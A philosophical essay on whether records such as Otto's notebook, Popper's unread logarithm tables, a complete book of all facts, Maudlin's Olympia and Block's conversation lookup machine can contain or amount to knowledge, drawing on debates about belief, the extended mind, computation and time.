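All these people need something to change before they can answer, and if the change needed is great enough, we should say they no longer know. One useful test is whether the person making the repair has to supply the answer. A surgeon can relieve the swelling without knowing the daughter's name, and the same thawing procedure would work for a woman called Ruth and a woman called Irene. But if a stroke has destroyed the connections that stored the daughter's name, the man doesn't know it until someone finds out what it is and teaches it to him again.

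Some cases fall between these. Suppose that after the damage, the man can still narrow his daughter's name down to two out of eight names that at first seem equally likely to him. Identifying one name out of eight takes 3 bits, and he still has 2 of them. A nurse might supply the missing bit by telling him the first letter. Until then, he has some information about the name but doesn't know it. If his memory had only been slow and the first letter had jogged it, we would be more inclined to say that he had known the name. There is probably no exact amount of help that separates knowing from not knowing.

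The test is also incomplete, because it shows whether the information has survived but gives no reason to count it as something the person knows. Suppose a nurse gives a man with severe amnesia his old diary, and he reads his daughter's name in it. The nurse doesn't need to know what the diary says, so she hasn't supplied the answer. But the answer was in the diary, and that doesn't show it was in him.

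### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) distinguishes between holding a belief without using it and merely being ready to form a belief one doesn't yet hold. Byerly, for example, is disposed to believe that he is seeing a black cat whenever he has the visual experience of one. When there is no cat, he still has this disposition, but he doesn't believe that he is seeing a cat. The sleeper already has her belief about her name and only has to recall it when someone wakes her.

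The distinction is harder to apply to arithmetic. For Rose and Schaffer, a dispositional belief is information available to the mind for endorsement. They think a normal adult knows many truths of basic arithmetic that she has never considered, and may well have infinitely many dispositional beliefs. Someone who takes Audi's distinction strictly will say that a woman who has never added 245 and 382 doesn't yet believe that they make 627, though she will a few seconds after she tries. This seems right for any sum that takes some work, because the work gives her something she lacked. It also explains what changed when duck_master read the product of 384,384 and 20,201 on his calculator. Before that, he was only in a position to form the belief.

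A woman with the book of all facts on her desk is in a similar position. She can come to believe any fact by turning to the right page. But if being able to look up a fact were enough to believe it, people with library cards would already believe most of what is in the library and would learn little by going there. Access to a record normally gives a person only the means to form new beliefs.

### Otto's notebook

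In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a notebook can do more than this. They consider two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, where he writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there too.

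Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also believed it before he consulted his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role in his life that memory plays in hers. They imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. They say the two men believe different things, although only their notebooks differ.

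One could say instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and that he forms a belief about the museum when he reads the page. On this view, he has what Audi would call a disposition to believe. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation takes "one step too many". We don't explain Inga's walk by saying she believes the address is in her memory, so they think mentioning the notebook whenever Otto acts is equally pointless.

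Before discussing Otto, Clark and Chalmers make an argument about mental processes. Players of the computer game Tetris fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim from the claim about Otto's beliefs, which she considers more contentious. The claim about beliefs also matters more here, because a notebook entry does nothing while Otto isn't reading it.

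Clark and Chalmers don't say that people believe everything in their notebooks. They list four features of Otto's case:

- He uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can easily get at the information in it.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

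They consider the first three crucial but are unsure about the fourth, because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

Clark and Chalmers also deal with several apparent differences between Otto and Inga. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she is too sleepy or drunk to use her memory, or when she is asleep. Otto's access to the notebook may be slow, but their friend Lucy is also slow to retrieve things from her unusual memory, and she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. If she could recover the address only with a struggle, or with a psychotherapist's help, Clark and Chalmers would be more reluctant to say that she believed it. Otto has to use his eyes, but the Terminator, in the film of that name, sees his memories displayed in front of him, and they still seem to be memories.

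One could also object that a person's only real beliefs are those they are using or thinking about. Clark and Chalmers admit that this may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief. But it would also mean that Inga had no belief about the museum before she thought about it, and that the sleeper has no belief about her name.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, the notebook doesn't believe anything. In their view, the believer is Otto, who is a system made up of a human being and his notebook. Suppose a thief steals the notebook and throws it into a cupboard. "53rd Street" is still written on the page, but Otto has lost a belief because nobody is relying on the notebook any more.

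Their account also does not imply that someone who carries the book of all facts believes everything in it. Suppose Otto carried that book instead of his notebook, could use its index to find anything in a second, and always trusted what he read. He would then satisfy the first three conditions for every fact. If those conditions were enough, he would believe every fact before opening the book and could never learn anything from it. The fourth condition avoids this result, because he would have accepted only a tiny part of the book in the past. That is a good reason to keep the condition, even though a few ordinary beliefs may not satisfy it.

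### Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think Clark and Chalmers are wrong to treat anything that works closely with a mind as part of it. Their chapter "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", in Menary's *The Extended Mind* (2010), opens with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was connected to a mathematician. The pencil doesn't do any thinking, even if the mathematician can't do a long calculation without it.

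Clark replies that he never claimed that a pencil or a notebook thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of something that does. This answers the joke, but it doesn't show that the notebook is such a part. A diver can't breathe underwater without her tank, but few people would call the tank one of her lungs. Clark and Chalmers need their comparison between Otto and Inga to show that the notebook is different from the tank.

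Adams and Aizawa also argue that genuine mental states have meanings of their own, while the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed on how to use English words. One reply is that some things in people's heads also depend on conventions. If a woman remembers a street sign by picturing it, the letters she pictures mean what they do because of English spelling. Adams and Aizawa can say that she also has to understand the image, and that her understanding doesn't consist of more letters. This seems right, but Otto also understands what he reads. The disagreement is then about whether every part of a belief needs a meaning of its own, and neither side has a decisive argument.

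Robert Rupert, in "Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition" (2004), points out that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, learning one set of associations often makes it harder to learn a new set. If a colleague gets a new telephone extension, Inga may keep remembering the old one, while Otto can cross it out and write the new one beside it. Rupert argues that psychologists can explain more by studying human memory than by studying a category so broad that it also includes notebooks.

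A supporter of Clark and Chalmers can reply that interference isn't essential to belief. We wouldn't conclude that someone had no beliefs because her old memories never interfered with her new ones. Rupert's argument is stronger as advice about how to study memory than as an account of who believes what, since we don't check for interference before deciding whether a friend believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. In a comment on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, Aizawa maintains that the four conditions aren't necessary and sufficient for memory. Another comment suggests that automatic trust isn't necessary. In a room built to distort perspective, one twin looks much larger than the other, and a viewer can distrust what she sees even though her eyesight is clearly part of how her mind works.

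Rupert prefers to say that Otto's thinking depends heavily on a tool that remains outside his mind, which fits Otto's behaviour just as well. Clark and Chalmers would object that this complicates the explanation needlessly. But sometimes we need to mention the notebook, for instance to explain why Otto has stopped under a street lamp. They could answer that we sometimes need to mention Inga's memory too, as when she tries to recall the address by picturing her last visit. The case remains difficult, but neither view would show that the book of all facts knows anything, because the notebook is either a record that Otto uses to form beliefs, as Rupert holds, or part of a believer, as Clark and Chalmers hold.

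### An examinee who feels she is guessing

The argument that a record knows nothing because it believes nothing depends on the assumption that knowledge requires belief. The best-known challenge to this assumption is Colin Radford's example of Jean, who feels certain that he doesn't know any English history. When someone asks him for dates, he gives many correct answers but feels that he is guessing. Radford thought Jean knew, without believing it, that Elizabeth I died in 1603. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory with.

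For *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed non-philosophers on a university campus in Wisconsin, offering passers-by a candy bar for completing a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

In their version of Radford's story, Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times. When the teacher says one minute is left, she panics, can't recall the date, decides she has to guess, and writes "1603". Of the readers asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 percent said she did, but only 37 percent of those asked whether she believed it said yes.

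| Character | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate, who panics and writes the right date | 87% | 37% |
| A driver who forgets that a bridge is closed and heads towards it | 67% | 50% |
| A professor who has seen that athletes do as well as other students but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| A woman who has just seen a film about creatures in taps and shouts when her friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
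| A husband who dismisses strong evidence of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |
| All five together | 77% | 41% |

The difference was statistically significant for Kate, for the professor and for the woman who had seen the film. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also tested whether people were avoiding the word "believe" only because the stronger word "know" was available. In another version, Kate wrote the wrong date, "1613", so she couldn't have known it. Only 27 percent said that she believed it, not much lower than the figure for the correct date. When they asked another 40 people directly whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel give this result little weight, because some people also say that one can know things that aren't true.

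To explain the results, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel adapt an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Knowing something is a capacity to get it right, and believing it is a tendency to act and think accordingly. A woman may be able to juggle six balls even though she drops them on most attempts. Similarly, the driver can recall that the bridge is closed, although he doesn't this morning.

Rose and Schaffer think that Kate believes the date all along and that panic masks her belief, as packaging masks a glass's fragility. The date is still in her memory, which is presumably why she writes "1603". They suspect that many people who denied she believed it were thinking of what was going through her mind at the time.

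They first asked people both questions about Kate, and 18 out of 35 said she knew the date but didn't believe it, much like the original result. When they explained that "still believe" meant that the date was still stored in Kate's mind, whether or not she could get at it, 28 out of 46 said she both knew and believed it, and only 9 said she only knew it. When they didn't explain the phrase but asked first about Dave, who was asleep, 25 out of 53 said Kate both knew and believed the date, and 10 said she only knew it.

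The results about Dave are good evidence that people use "believe" in more than one sense. The explained question is weaker evidence, because someone could agree that the date was still somewhere in Kate's memory without thinking that she believed it. Rose and Schaffer acknowledge a similar worry, which is partly why they tried other wordings. In one, they asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, and 55 percent said she both knew it and was disposed to believe it. But in Audi's terms, a person can be disposed to believe something she doesn't yet believe, so this question may have tested the wrong thing. Other researchers reported four more studies in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) and concluded that philosophers shouldn't assume that knowledge requires belief.

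Surveys can't settle what knowledge is, but these make it unwise to rest the case against the book of all facts on that assumption alone. They still don't make the book a better candidate for a knower. People presumably credit Kate with knowledge because she learned the date and can produce it, even though she doesn't trust her answer. Suppose her textbook is in the bag under her desk. It stores the date more reliably than she does, but it can't use the date to answer the exam question. On Ryle's view the textbook lacks the capacity required for knowledge, and on Rose and Schaffer's view it lacks the belief.

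### Popper's libraries

Karl Popper, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, treats the textbook as much more important. He divides the world into three parts: physical things; mental states, including dispositions to act; and theories, problems and arguments, considered apart from anyone who thinks of them. He calls the contents of the third part objective knowledge, or "knowledge without a knower". He thinks scientific knowledge is of this kind, and that most philosophers since Descartes have therefore been studying the wrong thing when they ask what it is for a person to know.

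Popper supports this with two thought experiments. In the first, all machines and tools are destroyed, along with everyone's knowledge of how to make and use them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from books. After much suffering, civilisation may recover. In the second, the libraries are destroyed as well. People could still learn from books, but there are none to read, and Popper thinks civilisation won't return for many thousands of years.

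This persuasively demonstrates that libraries matter, and that what matters about them isn't in anybody's head at the time. But we can add a third experiment, in which the libraries survive and people permanently lose the ability to learn from them. The books would then help civilisation no more than if they had burned. The three cases suggest that recovery needs both books and readers. Someone who thinks that only people know things can accept this and say that libraries contain what people need to know things again.

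Popper argues that a book can contain knowledge even if nobody reads it. He imagines a computer that prints a series of books of logarithms, which no person has written. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use, and many of the figures may never be read. Popper says that each figure still contains objective knowledge. He compares an unread book to a wasps' nest, which is still a nest after the wasps have left it.

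According to Popper, something is a book because it has the potential to be understood. This potential is a disposition, like fragility, and can exist even if it is never realized. Suppose humans die out and visitors from another planet find the unread tables. They might notice that the figures printed for 2 (0.30103) and 3 (0.47712) add up to the figure for 6, and that the same thing happens whenever one number is the product of two others. From this they could work out what the tables are for. Popper concludes that it is enough that somebody could decipher them.

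If a notebook or library holds knowledge because people can read it, they must be able to do so without supplying the knowledge themselves. Almost any set of marks can be read as almost anything if we are free to invent the code, so a determined reader could read a table of logarithms into the scratches on a rock. But she would have to put the logarithms into the code herself, like a nurse who has to tell a patient his daughter's name. Printed tables pass this test because their reader doesn't have to supply the logarithms, just as a surgeon who relieves the patient's swelling doesn't have to supply the name.

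Popper's account still doesn't imply that the tables know anything, since he calls objective knowledge knowledge without a knower. He also uses "knowledge" more broadly than most philosophers, to include false theories as well as true ones, so a book containing the negation of every fact would contain objective knowledge too. Popper says it is "of no interest" whether he is entitled to call this knowledge. He is interested in how theories have properties their inventors never gave them. People invented the counting numbers, for example, but had to discover which of them are prime.

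### Why Popper still needs people

For Popper, objective knowledge grows by trial and error. Someone starts from a problem, proposes a tentative theory, and looks for mistakes in it, which leads to new problems. A scientist can discard a false theory and survive, while an animal that acts on a false belief may die. But a library doesn't propose theories or look for mistakes in them by itself.

The philosopher Susan Haack replied to Popper in a 1979 paper, "Epistemology With a Knowing Subject". In her book *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), she objects to his account of how scientists find mistakes. Suppose a theory implies that a strip of litmus paper will stay blue, and a chemist sees it turn red. The statement "The paper turned red" contradicts the theory. But Popper held that only a statement can justify another statement, so seeing the paper could cause her to accept this statement but could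 not justify her in accepting it. Haack objects that we then have no reason to think the theory is false, because it conflicts with a statement that scientists have decided to accept without any reason from experience.

Popper could answer that other chemists can test the statement by repeating the experiment. But each repetition ends with someone accepting another statement about what happened, and the same question arises about that one. It is much more plausible that the chemist has a reason to reject the theory because she saw the paper turn red. If so, an account of scientific knowledge has to mention people who form beliefs from what they see. Haack can agree with Popper that theories are worth studying apart from the people who hold them, but her criticism is that we can't explain why it is reasonable to prefer one theory to another if we leave those people out.

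### Knowledge that keeps itself in existence

The physicist David Deutsch accepts Popper's idea of knowledge without a knower and tries to express it in physical terms. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he defines knowledge as information that, in a suitable physical environment, tends to cause itself to stay there. His collaborator, the physicist Chiara Marletto, develops the idea in *The Science of Can and Can't* (2021). Neither physicist requires that anything believe or understand the information for it to count as knowledge.

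Their clearest example is a gene. Suppose one stretch of a bear's DNA helps make its fur thick, while another does nothing. If a copying error spoils the first, cubs that inherit the error are more likely to freeze, so over many generations the working version survives. An error in the second makes no difference to the cubs, so nothing preserves the old version. The first stretch contains knowledge about how to keep bears warm, although no bear understands it. The second may happen to last for a long time, as a scratch on a rock may, but not because of what it does.

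The same account applies to useful books. Navigators who rely on a good table of logarithms will want new copies, and if a printer gets a figure wrong, someone whose calculations fail may notice and correct it. The right figures therefore help cause their own survival. Popper's unread tables are harder to classify. They last because paper is durable, and wrong figures would last just as long, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure the tables have no semantic information. But Deutsch's definition is about what information tends to do in a suitable environment, and the unread tables would presumably have the same effect as the others if navigators started to use them. So we can say that they contain knowledge whose tendency to preserve itself is blocked by the lack of readers.

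The cosmic recorder's footage also tends to preserve itself if suitable environments can include imagined historians who treasure it, but not if they include only the empty space through which the recorder travels. Under this definition, whether a record counts as knowledge therefore depends on where it is and who else is there.

Deutsch's account also separates knowledge from truth. A chain letter may survive for decades because it falsely promises good luck to anyone who copies it. Deutsch can reasonably say that the letter contains knowledge of how to get people to copy letters, but this isn't knowledge of what the letter says. On the other hand, a mayor may read a ledger that accurately records what he did and burn it because it proves his guilt. If an auditor had reached it first, she would have made copies and known that the mayor was guilty. She would still have known this even if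 he had burned every copy that night while she slept.

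## Would a record of the universe know because it describes knowers?

One page in the book of all facts gives the state of every cell in the auditor's brain as she sleeps, and later pages give the states that follow as she wakes, remembers the ledger and calls a newspaper. The book therefore describes whatever it is in her brain that makes her know the mayor is guilty. Someone could argue that a mind is a pattern rather than a particular kind of stuff. Since her whole pattern is on these pages, the book would then contain someone who knows that the mayor is guilty, along with everyone else who has ever known anything.

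### Describing and doing

The obvious reply is that describing a process is different from carrying it out. A complete account of a fire doesn't burn the paper it is written on. Likewise, the book contains only a description of the auditor.

A defender of the book can answer that thinking is more like adding than like burning. A machine that simulates a fire gives off no flames, but a machine that simulates a calculator adding 2 and 3 really does add them. Perhaps an exact enough simulation of the auditor's thinking would also be thinking. But the machine adds by carrying out the steps, and a page stating that a calculator showed 2, then 3, then 5 doesn't carry them out.

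Even carrying out the steps may not be enough. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a robot double of you whose computer brain contains a description of your psychology. When someone asks the double for its favourite philosopher, the computer works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it. Block doubts that working out what you would think is the same as thinking it. To make the doubt more vivid, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a Chinese manual on how your mind works. This person can deduce which noise you would make without understanding the question or the answer.

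Block admits this is only a sketch of an argument. He also thinks some systems that manipulate symbols could be intelligent, provided the causal relations among their states mirror those among our mental states. So it is open to dispute whether the double thinks. The book is an easier case because it contains the description, but nobody is working anything out from it.

### A universe that stays still

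This reply contrasts a process with a static object. But if the block universe view is right, the auditor's whole life is part of a universe that, as a whole, never changes. Her brain at midnight and her brain at seven are two parts of this universe, much as the page about midnight and the page about seven are two parts of the book. Yet she knows that the mayor is guilty. If a changeless universe can contain knowers, we can reasonably ask why a changeless book, with a part corresponding to each part of that universe, should contain only descriptions of them.

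Seen from outside, the auditor's life is as static as the book, so we can't answer by pointing out that the book is static. Adding change to the record wouldn't help it either. If someone projected the cosmic recorder's footage, the image of the auditor would change from moment to moment, but it would be no better a candidate for knowing anything than the unprojected film.

A better answer is that the parts of the universe depend on one another in a way that the parts of the book don't. The stones in an arch hold one another up even though none of them moves, but cutting a stone out of a photograph of the arch leaves the rest of the picture in place. Similarly, the auditor wakes at seven believing that the mayor is guilty because of the state her brain was in at midnight. If a stroke had changed that state, her brain at seven would have been different, whereas a printer can change the page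 about midnight without affecting the page about seven. Nobody in a block universe can change what happened at midnight, but it can still be true that if midnight had been different, seven o'clock would have been too.

The pages depend on each other only in the sense that both depend on what happened to the auditor. If she had had a stroke, both pages would have been different, because the book states every fact, but neither page would have changed because of the other. Two newspapers that print the same football score are related in the same way.

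The difference also shows up in a computer. Suppose an engineer saves the contents of a computer's memory after each step of a long multiplication, and later loads the saved states back into memory in the same order. The memory goes through the same changes both times, but in the replay no step depends on the one before. If a stray particle had flipped a digit halfway through the original calculation, the error could have carried through to the final answer. In the replay, the next saved state would overwrite the error.

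### If laws only summarise what happens

This answer may seem to assume that earlier states produce later ones, which some philosophers in the tradition of David Hume deny. In their view, the world is just one thing after another, and a law of nature is part of the simplest and most informative summary of the overall pattern. The auditor's brain states at midnight and at seven fit this pattern, but the first doesn't bring about the second in any deeper sense. The two pages about her brain also fit a pattern, because they describe the same events in the same order. If only a pattern connects her brain states, the book may seem to have everything she has.

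A Humean can resist this conclusion, because the laws have to summarise everything, including paper and ink. Printed marks normally stay as they are unless something disturbs them, and changing the marks on one sheet doesn't change those on the next. A rule for getting from one page of this book to the next would fail for most other books, and even for a copy of this one with a misprint. A Humean can work out what would have happened if midnight had been different by keeping the laws fixed and tracing the effects of the change. The auditor's brain at seven would be different, but the page about seven would be the same. The Humean can therefore draw the same distinction as everyone else, though she will say it depends on the pattern of the whole world.

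She would find the distinction harder to draw in a universe that contained only the book. The simplest summary of that universe might include a rule for getting from each page to the next, since no other paper would break the rule. She might then have to say that the pages obey laws like ours, with page order taking the place of time. But the book would no longer be a record, because nothing would exist outside it to record. It would be more like a second universe, written in letters. Any knowers it contained would be there because its parts were related as the parts of our universe are, not because it described anyone.

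### Barbour's instants

The physicist Julian Barbour's proposal in *The End of Time* (1999) is stranger than a block universe, because he denies that the universe has a history at all. As Butterfield explains in *The End of Time?*, a review of the book, Barbour believes that all the possible arrangements of the universe at an instant are equally real. One can draw a smooth curve through these arrangements mathematically, but no such curve is the actual course of events.

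Some instants contain what look like traces of a past, such as fossils, diaries and memories. Barbour calls these instants "time capsules", which *On Time chez Dummett* (2014) defines as instantaneous configurations that encode the appearance of history. *Back to Parmenides* (2016) quotes him as writing that "the instant is not in time; time is in the instant." He uses time capsules to explain why we think that things happen. If a woman seems to see a kingfisher fly across a pond, then according to Barbour her brain at that one instant contains several images of the bird in slightly different positions, and she experiences them together as motion.

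If Barbour is right, no state of the universe produces another, and a single motionless arrangement of matter can have an experience. But this does not show that the book contains knowers, because on his account the woman's experience goes with the configuration of her brain. A page describing her brain is ink and paper, arranged very differently, and Barbour gives no reason to think that it would share her experience.

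Barbour's account of experience is also disputed. Butterfield objects that even our most immediate mental states last for some time, and asks whether anyone could feel deep grief for only a second. He accepts the commonplace of psychology that seeing motion involves combining several recent images in the brain at roughly the same time, but says this doesn't support the far more radical claim that there was never any motion. *Back to Parmenides* agrees with most of what Barbour says, but argues that an experience corresponds to a region of similar configurations rather than to a single one. *The Problem of Time and Quantum Cosmology in the Relational Particle Mechanics* (2011) treats what distinguishes time capsules from other instants as an open question. Barbour also says that if we could see the universe as it is, we would see that it is static. *Recent Conceptual Consequences of Loop Quantum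 Gravity. Part III* objects that physicists call something static by reference to a time variable, so the word doesn't apply to what lies beneath time.

Barbour's claims here are about experience, whereas knowledge requires truth. If there was no past, a woman who seems to remember eating breakfast doesn't know that she ate it, because she didn't. Butterfield mentions that the physicist John Bell drew a comparison with the idea that God created the Earth in 4004 BC, with trees that already had annual rings. The innermost rings of an old tree would then look like a record of years that never happened. Similarly, a time capsule might be full of memories and contain no knowledge of the past.

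It is also hard to say what a sleeper would know in one of Barbour's instants. She knows her name because she would give it if someone woke her, but that depends on how the instant in which she is asleep is connected to others in which she is awake. Barbour could perhaps define this connection using the mathematical curves, but then what the sleeper knows at an instant would depend on more than that instant.

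### Rocks that compute

Many philosophers and computer scientists think that anything that carries out the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of. If a thing could carry out a computation just by having the right series of states, we would have good reason to think that the pages about the auditor's brain carry out the same computation as her brain.

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that, by this kind of standard, nearly everything computes everything. He considers a finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. This one alternates between states A and B. He then takes an ordinary object, such as a rock, and divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven stages. Radiation and gravity from outside keep affecting the rock, so he assumes that it is never in the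 same total physical state twice. He defines state *a* as being in stage 1, 3, 5 or 7, and state *b* as being in stage 2, 4 or 6. The rock therefore goes through *abababa*, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, because we can group the stages however we like. Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that this seems to imply that a human being and a rock have the same functional organization. Putnam concluded that having a mind can't just be carrying out a computation.

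Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's standard is too weak. A thing carries out a computation only if it would reliably go from any given state into the right next one. The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if conditions outside the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have gone into a physical state that isn't on Putnam's list. Second, an automaton's rule may say that state C leads to state D even if the automaton never enters C on this occasion, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that part of the rule.

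Putnam's rock matches only the states the automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers says that a clockwork toy, or even "a videotape of my life", might match every state he passes through and still have no cognition. The cosmic recorder has, in effect, a videotape of everyone's life. Changing one frame would make no difference to the next, so the recording lacks the dependence between states that Chalmers requires.

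Chalmers admits that his requirement is too permissive by itself. A rock would satisfy it for every automaton without inputs if the rock contained a part that reliably ticked through a series of states and a dial that stayed wherever someone set it. The requirement is harder to satisfy for automata with inputs, but it is still too permissive. For example, a machine that always outputs zero, and also has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, technically counts as carrying out the computation of a machine that works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs zero either way.

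Chalmers therefore proposes that the states of a mind have many separate parts, as the states of a brain do, and that each part must affect the others in the right way. A system could still meet this requirement trivially, but only if every part recorded the previous state of every part. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers would like to exclude such a system on principle, but leaves open exactly how to do it.

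The book of all facts includes what would have happened in other circumstances, such as what the auditor would have believed if the ledger had been blank, and how each of her neurons would have responded. These sentences describe the structure that Chalmers requires, but the book itself doesn't have that structure, because changing one of its pages has no effect on the next.

### Olympia

One might still wonder why events that never happen should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a limited period, not Putnam's full conclusion. If the trace is all that matters, Chalmers has not excluded the rock, and a recording might be enough too.

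In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argues against relying on what never happens. He takes consciousness to depend only on the physical activity going on at the time. He argues that this can't be true if both running the right program is enough for an experience and a system that computes nothing of interest has no experiences.

Maudlin imagines a clockwork machine called Klara, which reads and writes on a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. Suppose when Klara runs a certain program from a certain starting arrangement of water, she has a toothache. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order she visits them on this run, using pipes to connect the copies of any trough she visits more than once. He then builds a simple arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara would have done.

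The arm makes the same movements whatever is in the troughs, so it is much like a recording of Klara's run. Maudlin says the arm isn't processing any information. But he then attaches a float to each trough and connects the float to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds at the step she would have reached. If the water in a trough ever differs from what it was on Klara's run, the float moves, the block comes out, and that copy takes over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole device Olympia. She would do the right thing whatever was in the troughs, so she is running Klara's program.

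When Olympia starts with the original arrangement of water, none of the floats moves and every copy of Klara stays still. The arm does all the work. Yet if running the program is what causes a toothache, Olympia has one and the arm alone doesn't. Maudlin then imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each Klara, without touching them. The metal would jam the gears if they started to turn, so Olympia would no longer be running the program, and the toothache would vanish. It is hard to believe that a piece of metal could stop a toothache without touching anything.

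Unlike Putnam, Maudlin doesn't claim that everything computes everything, and Klein notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument doesn't need that claim. *Conscious Computations* responds that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the computation itself. Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a note but doesn't try to answer it there.

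The argument is much less persuasive for knowledge, because inactive parts of a system clearly can matter to what it knows. If, while the auditor was in dreamless sleep, a tiny clot destroyed the inactive connections that store what she read in the ledger, she would stop knowing that the mayor is guilty. Most of what a person knows depends on what unused parts of the brain would do, though perhaps a pain can't.

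Maudlin recognises that intelligence and understanding seem to depend on dispositions more than consciousness does, but he still sees a problem with treating understanding as a matter of running a program. Suppose Olympia solves a puzzle by moving her arm. On that view, adding the pieces of metal would make her solution stupid rather than intelligent, even though her arm would move in just the same way.

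We can avoid this odd result by distinguishing what someone knows from what guides a particular action. A man who knows the capital of Austria may read "Vienna" aloud from a card without using that knowledge. If Klara could know things, Olympia might know them too because of the copies ready to take over, even though she didn't use that knowledge to solve the puzzle. The pieces of metal would then take away her knowledge without changing how she solved the puzzle. Maudlin concludes that a program can't be enough for a mind unless the system's physical activity directly supports the relations that the program requires. Neither the arm nor the film of the auditor's life meets that condition.

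### Minds in the dust

Maudlin also discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone's neurons end up scattered across the universe, each with a device that makes it fire at the right moment. The pattern of firing is the same as before, but each neuron would now fire regardless of what the others did. Maudlin says the neurons therefore no longer have functional roles. Someone who thought this didn't matter could also drop the devices, the neurons and the right order.

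Greg Egan explores this idea in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). Its main character runs a simulated copy of himself and computes the copy's mental states out of order, but the copy notices nothing unusual. This suggests what Egan calls the dust theory, the idea that a mind's states can be scattered through space and time in any order and still form a continuous experience. On this theory, the pages about the auditor would contain her experiences even if someone tore them out and scattered them.

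One could object that the scattered states have no causal connection. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan replies that, according to the theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. This resembles the Humean view, but a Humean can still require the correlations to follow from a simple summary of the whole world. If we can pick out grains of dust one by one and arrange them as we please, we can find almost any pattern.

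Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously. He has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds, but he thinks the order we observe is strong evidence against it. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were equally real, far more observers would be surrounded by chaos than would live in a universe with simple, uniform laws like ours. A typical observer should therefore expect ordinary objects to change in lawless ways, but we don't see this happen.

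Even if the theory were true, it wouldn't support the claim that the book knows things because it describes knowers. Every mind the book describes would also be in a heap of gravel, so describing minds accurately wouldn't affect whether the book contained any. The theory is also about experience rather than knowledge. The gravel would contain an auditor who remembers a real ledger and another with identical memories who never saw one. At most the first would know that the mayor was guilty, and that difference would have to come from something other than the pattern of their memories.

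### A record that answers back

Block's best-known machine is a harder case because it is a stored record that responds to people. He imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour and save them on tape. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. If the programmers imitate Block's Aunt Bertha, the machine will answer any remark as she might have.

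The tape would have to be enormous. Suppose a conversation is only 1,000 characters long, which is less than 200 words or so, and uses 30 symbols. There are 30 choices for each character, so the number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀30) ≈ 10^(1000 × 1.477) = 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

Most of the 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, the programmers would have to store 10⁴⁷⁷ of them. Block himself estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, giving 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence just *is* the capacity to give sensible answers.

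Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man may play brilliantly, but his moves aren't evidence of his own ability. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, because it would still only search a list. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, and he says in a note that the machine has no mental states, which would mean that it has no beliefs.

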